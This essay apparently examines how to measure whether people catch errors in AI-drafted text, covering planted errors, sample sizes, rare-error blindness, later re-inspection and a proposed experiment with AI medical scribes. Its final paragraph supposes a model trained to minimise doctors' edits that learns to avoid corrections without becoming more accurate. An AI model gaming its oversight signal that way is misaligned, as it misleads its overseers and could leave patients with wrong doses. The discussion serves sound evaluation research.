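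The model itself is probably the best source of realistic errors. Experts can compare some of its old drafts with the recordings or other sources, collect the errors they find, and plant similar ones in correct passages of new drafts. The NASA documents contained defects of this kind. But the collection leaves out errors that the experts missed, so the planted errors may be somewhat too easy to catch.

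Some of the planted errors should be omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers put 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The errors in their first set were so basic that the models they tried caught nearly all of them. To make good errors, they had to delete text as well as alter it.

A language model can write the planted errors, but people should check that they read naturally, because odd wording could give them away. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters did this for 50 contradictions written by a model. AI reviewers still did worse on real mistakes than on the planted contradictions, so even after such a check, the detection rate for planted errors may overstate the rate for real ones.

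*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a design that would also work for testing human correctors. The researchers made three altered copies of each paper and kept a clean one. Each altered copy had only four errors, one each in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general content. Across the three copies, each kind of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. The clean copy shows how often a reviewer objects to correct text. The researchers caution that a "subtle" citation error may not be as hard to find as a "subtle" mathematical one. The same problem would arise when comparing misspellings with wrong doses.

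### How many planted errors a test needs

If correctors find a fraction *r* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about

± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

At a detection rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is 9 percentage points with 100 errors and 4 points with 500. A sample of 100 errors of each kind is enough to show a large gap between surface and deep errors. If correctors find 80% of the surface errors and 30% of the deep ones, the gap is 50 points, plus or minus 12. Small improvements are much harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% after new instructions, a team needs about 350 errors in each group.

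These figures assume that each result is independent. If ten people each read the same 20 errors, the team has 200 results but only 20 errors, some of which nearly everyone will catch. With a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same error, the 200 results are worth only

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

independent ones. It is better to plant many different errors and show each to a few people. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) allows for this problem by grouping its results by planted error, in 145 groups.

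Correctors shouldn't know how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), researchers told GPT-5.4 how many errors each passage contained. Its score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20. A team that only counted the reported errors would have wrongly concluded that the model had become excellent at finding them. Some human reviewers for the *BMJ* looked harder once they realised that someone had deliberately put errors in their test paper.

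### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People can also change how they search without any hint, just because they find errors often or rarely. Psychologists have studied this mostly with images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and co-authors in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

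The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists in the screening service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers. The images were the same, so the difference can't have come from how hard the cancers were to see.

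Reading a clinic note is different from looking for a tumour, but Bottoms and colleagues' work on the Moses illusion suggests that readers also miss more errors when errors are rare. A realistic test therefore has to keep planted errors rare, so it needs many drafts. If only one draft in 20 contains a planted error, a team that wants 350 errors needs 7,000 drafts.

People may find fewer targets when targets are rare because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the research in terms of such shifts in the evidence people require. If this is the cause, people should also raise fewer false alarms, so a test should record both false alarms and targets found.

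Planted errors are more promising as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it, because studies of image searches offer little encouragement that they would keep correctors alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not increase the share of cancers found compared with having two people screen each image.

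A team that plants errors in real work must also make sure none of them causes harm. In clinical notes, this means removing each planted error after the doctor signs and before anyone can act on the note.

### Checking again later

Another approach is to let correctors finish as usual, then have someone with more time or expertise look for the errors they left. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large technology company did this with its software. Between 2019 and 2021, experts from other divisions inspected about 2.5 million lines of code that should already have passed review and testing, and reported 3,292 defects.

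| Kind of defect | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 193 | 6% |
| Security flaw | 386 | 12% |
| Breach of the company's coding standards | 958 | 29% |
| Breach of accepted good practice | 1,755 | 53% |

Of the defects, 527 were major, 1,683 moderate and 1,082 minor. The inspectors found an average of one major defect per 4,700 lines.

The numbers show that serious faults get past both review and testing. But they exclude the defects that the original reviewers caught, so they don't show which kinds the reviewers were best at finding. The reviewers may also have noticed some of the defects that remained, because they often marked breaches of coding standards as "optional" and the authors then left them in.

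The later inspection also had flaws. Managers chose some of the projects because they were prone to problems. Inspectors had about two weeks, on top of their usual work, and one got through only a fifth of a 50,000-line assignment. In the most recent round, one inspector reported 112 defects and another reported none. Inspectors didn't know the project, so they found it hard to judge whether the code did what the business needed. Some focused on style to avoid arguments with the code's authors. These problems would tend to hide deep errors more than surface ones.

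A team can correct for a weak second check by planting errors to measure how many it misses. Suppose editors repair 30 deep errors in a set of drafts, and specialists later find 35 more. If the specialists catch only half of the deep errors planted for them, they probably found about half of the real ones too, so about 70 remained after editing. The editors therefore caught about 30% of the deep errors, not the 46% (30 of 65) suggested by the uncorrected counts.

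A careful second check takes a lot of work, so a team may want to focus it on suspicious drafts. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Software ranked passages by risk, and a panel of language models then judged a sample. The panel found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest passages (95% interval 24.2 to 32.1%). But checking the riskiest fifth of the whole collection would have caught only an estimated 40% of the major errors.

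To estimate the overall error rate, a team has to check some randomly chosen low-risk drafts as well as high-risk ones, and weight each group's error rate by its share of all drafts. If a tenth of drafts are high-risk and 28% of those have an error, compared with 3% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 3% = 5.5%. Without weighting, a sample with equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk drafts would give 15.5%.

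The count can also include errors that people discover when they use the text, such as a dose that a pharmacist queries. Correctors missed these errors, but the ones that come to light are more likely to be those that somebody can notice and prove.

### An experiment that would test all three views

An experiment that combined these methods could decide between the surface, signal and task views, which none of the methods could do alone. For example, 100 doctors using AI scribes could each hold eight recorded consultations with actors playing patients. The experimenters would know the correct doses and symptoms from the actors' scripts, and no real patients would be at risk.

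An AI scribe drafts the 800 notes. The experimenters plant one error in each of 160 of them, split equally among misspellings, contradictions, wrong doses and omissions. One note in five is a plausible share, since an audit of commercial scribes found errors in 31% of notes. Experts also compare every draft with its recording to find the scribe's own errors.

Each doctor first edits the notes of her own consultations as she normally would. Then she edits 32 notes from other doctors' consultations, half of them with the recording and half without. For these 32 notes, half of the doctors are told to check the medical content and the other half get no special instructions. No doctor edits under both conditions, because she couldn't forget the instruction to check once she had read it. Each draft is edited five times, once by the doctor who was there and once under each of the four combinations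 of instructions and access to the recording. At five minutes a note, the editing takes about 330 hours.

With 40 planted errors of each kind, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Robert found, in which comparing with the original raised the share of accuracy errors corrected from 18% to 46%. Detecting smaller effects would require more notes.

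If the signal view is right, doctors will catch most of the wrong doses and omissions in notes of their own consultations. If they catch nearly all the misspellings but few of the deep errors, that is evidence against the view. If the task view is right, instructions alone should help doctors find contradictions in the other readings, because all the evidence is on the page, but they should also need the recording to find wrong doses and omissions. If doctors who have both the instructions and the recording still miss far more deep errors than misspellings, the surface view applies to more than careless reading.

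To see how the edited notes affect a trained model, the experimenters would train a separate copy of the same model on the edited notes from each of the five sets of readings. They would train another copy on the unedited drafts and another on notes that experts had fully corrected. Yu and colleagues saw an effect from corrections of responses to about 1,400 prompts, so 800 notes might be enough, though a larger set would be safer.

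The planted doses could help here if all 40 were exactly double the correct dose. If every note contains one dose, a copy trained on the unedited drafts should learn to double about 5% of doses. A copy trained on notes in which doctors had caught 60% of these errors should double about 2%. The experimenters would need to test each copy on roughly 600 new consultations to tell those rates apart reliably. These consultations could be written scripts, since a program can compare the dose in each note with the dose in its script.

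Finally, they would train one more copy to minimise how much doctors without the recording or special instructions edit its notes. They would then measure how much doctors edit its new notes, and have experts count the errors in those notes by checking them against the scripts. If the editing falls but the number of wrong doses and omissions doesn't, the model has learned to avoid corrections without becoming more accurate.
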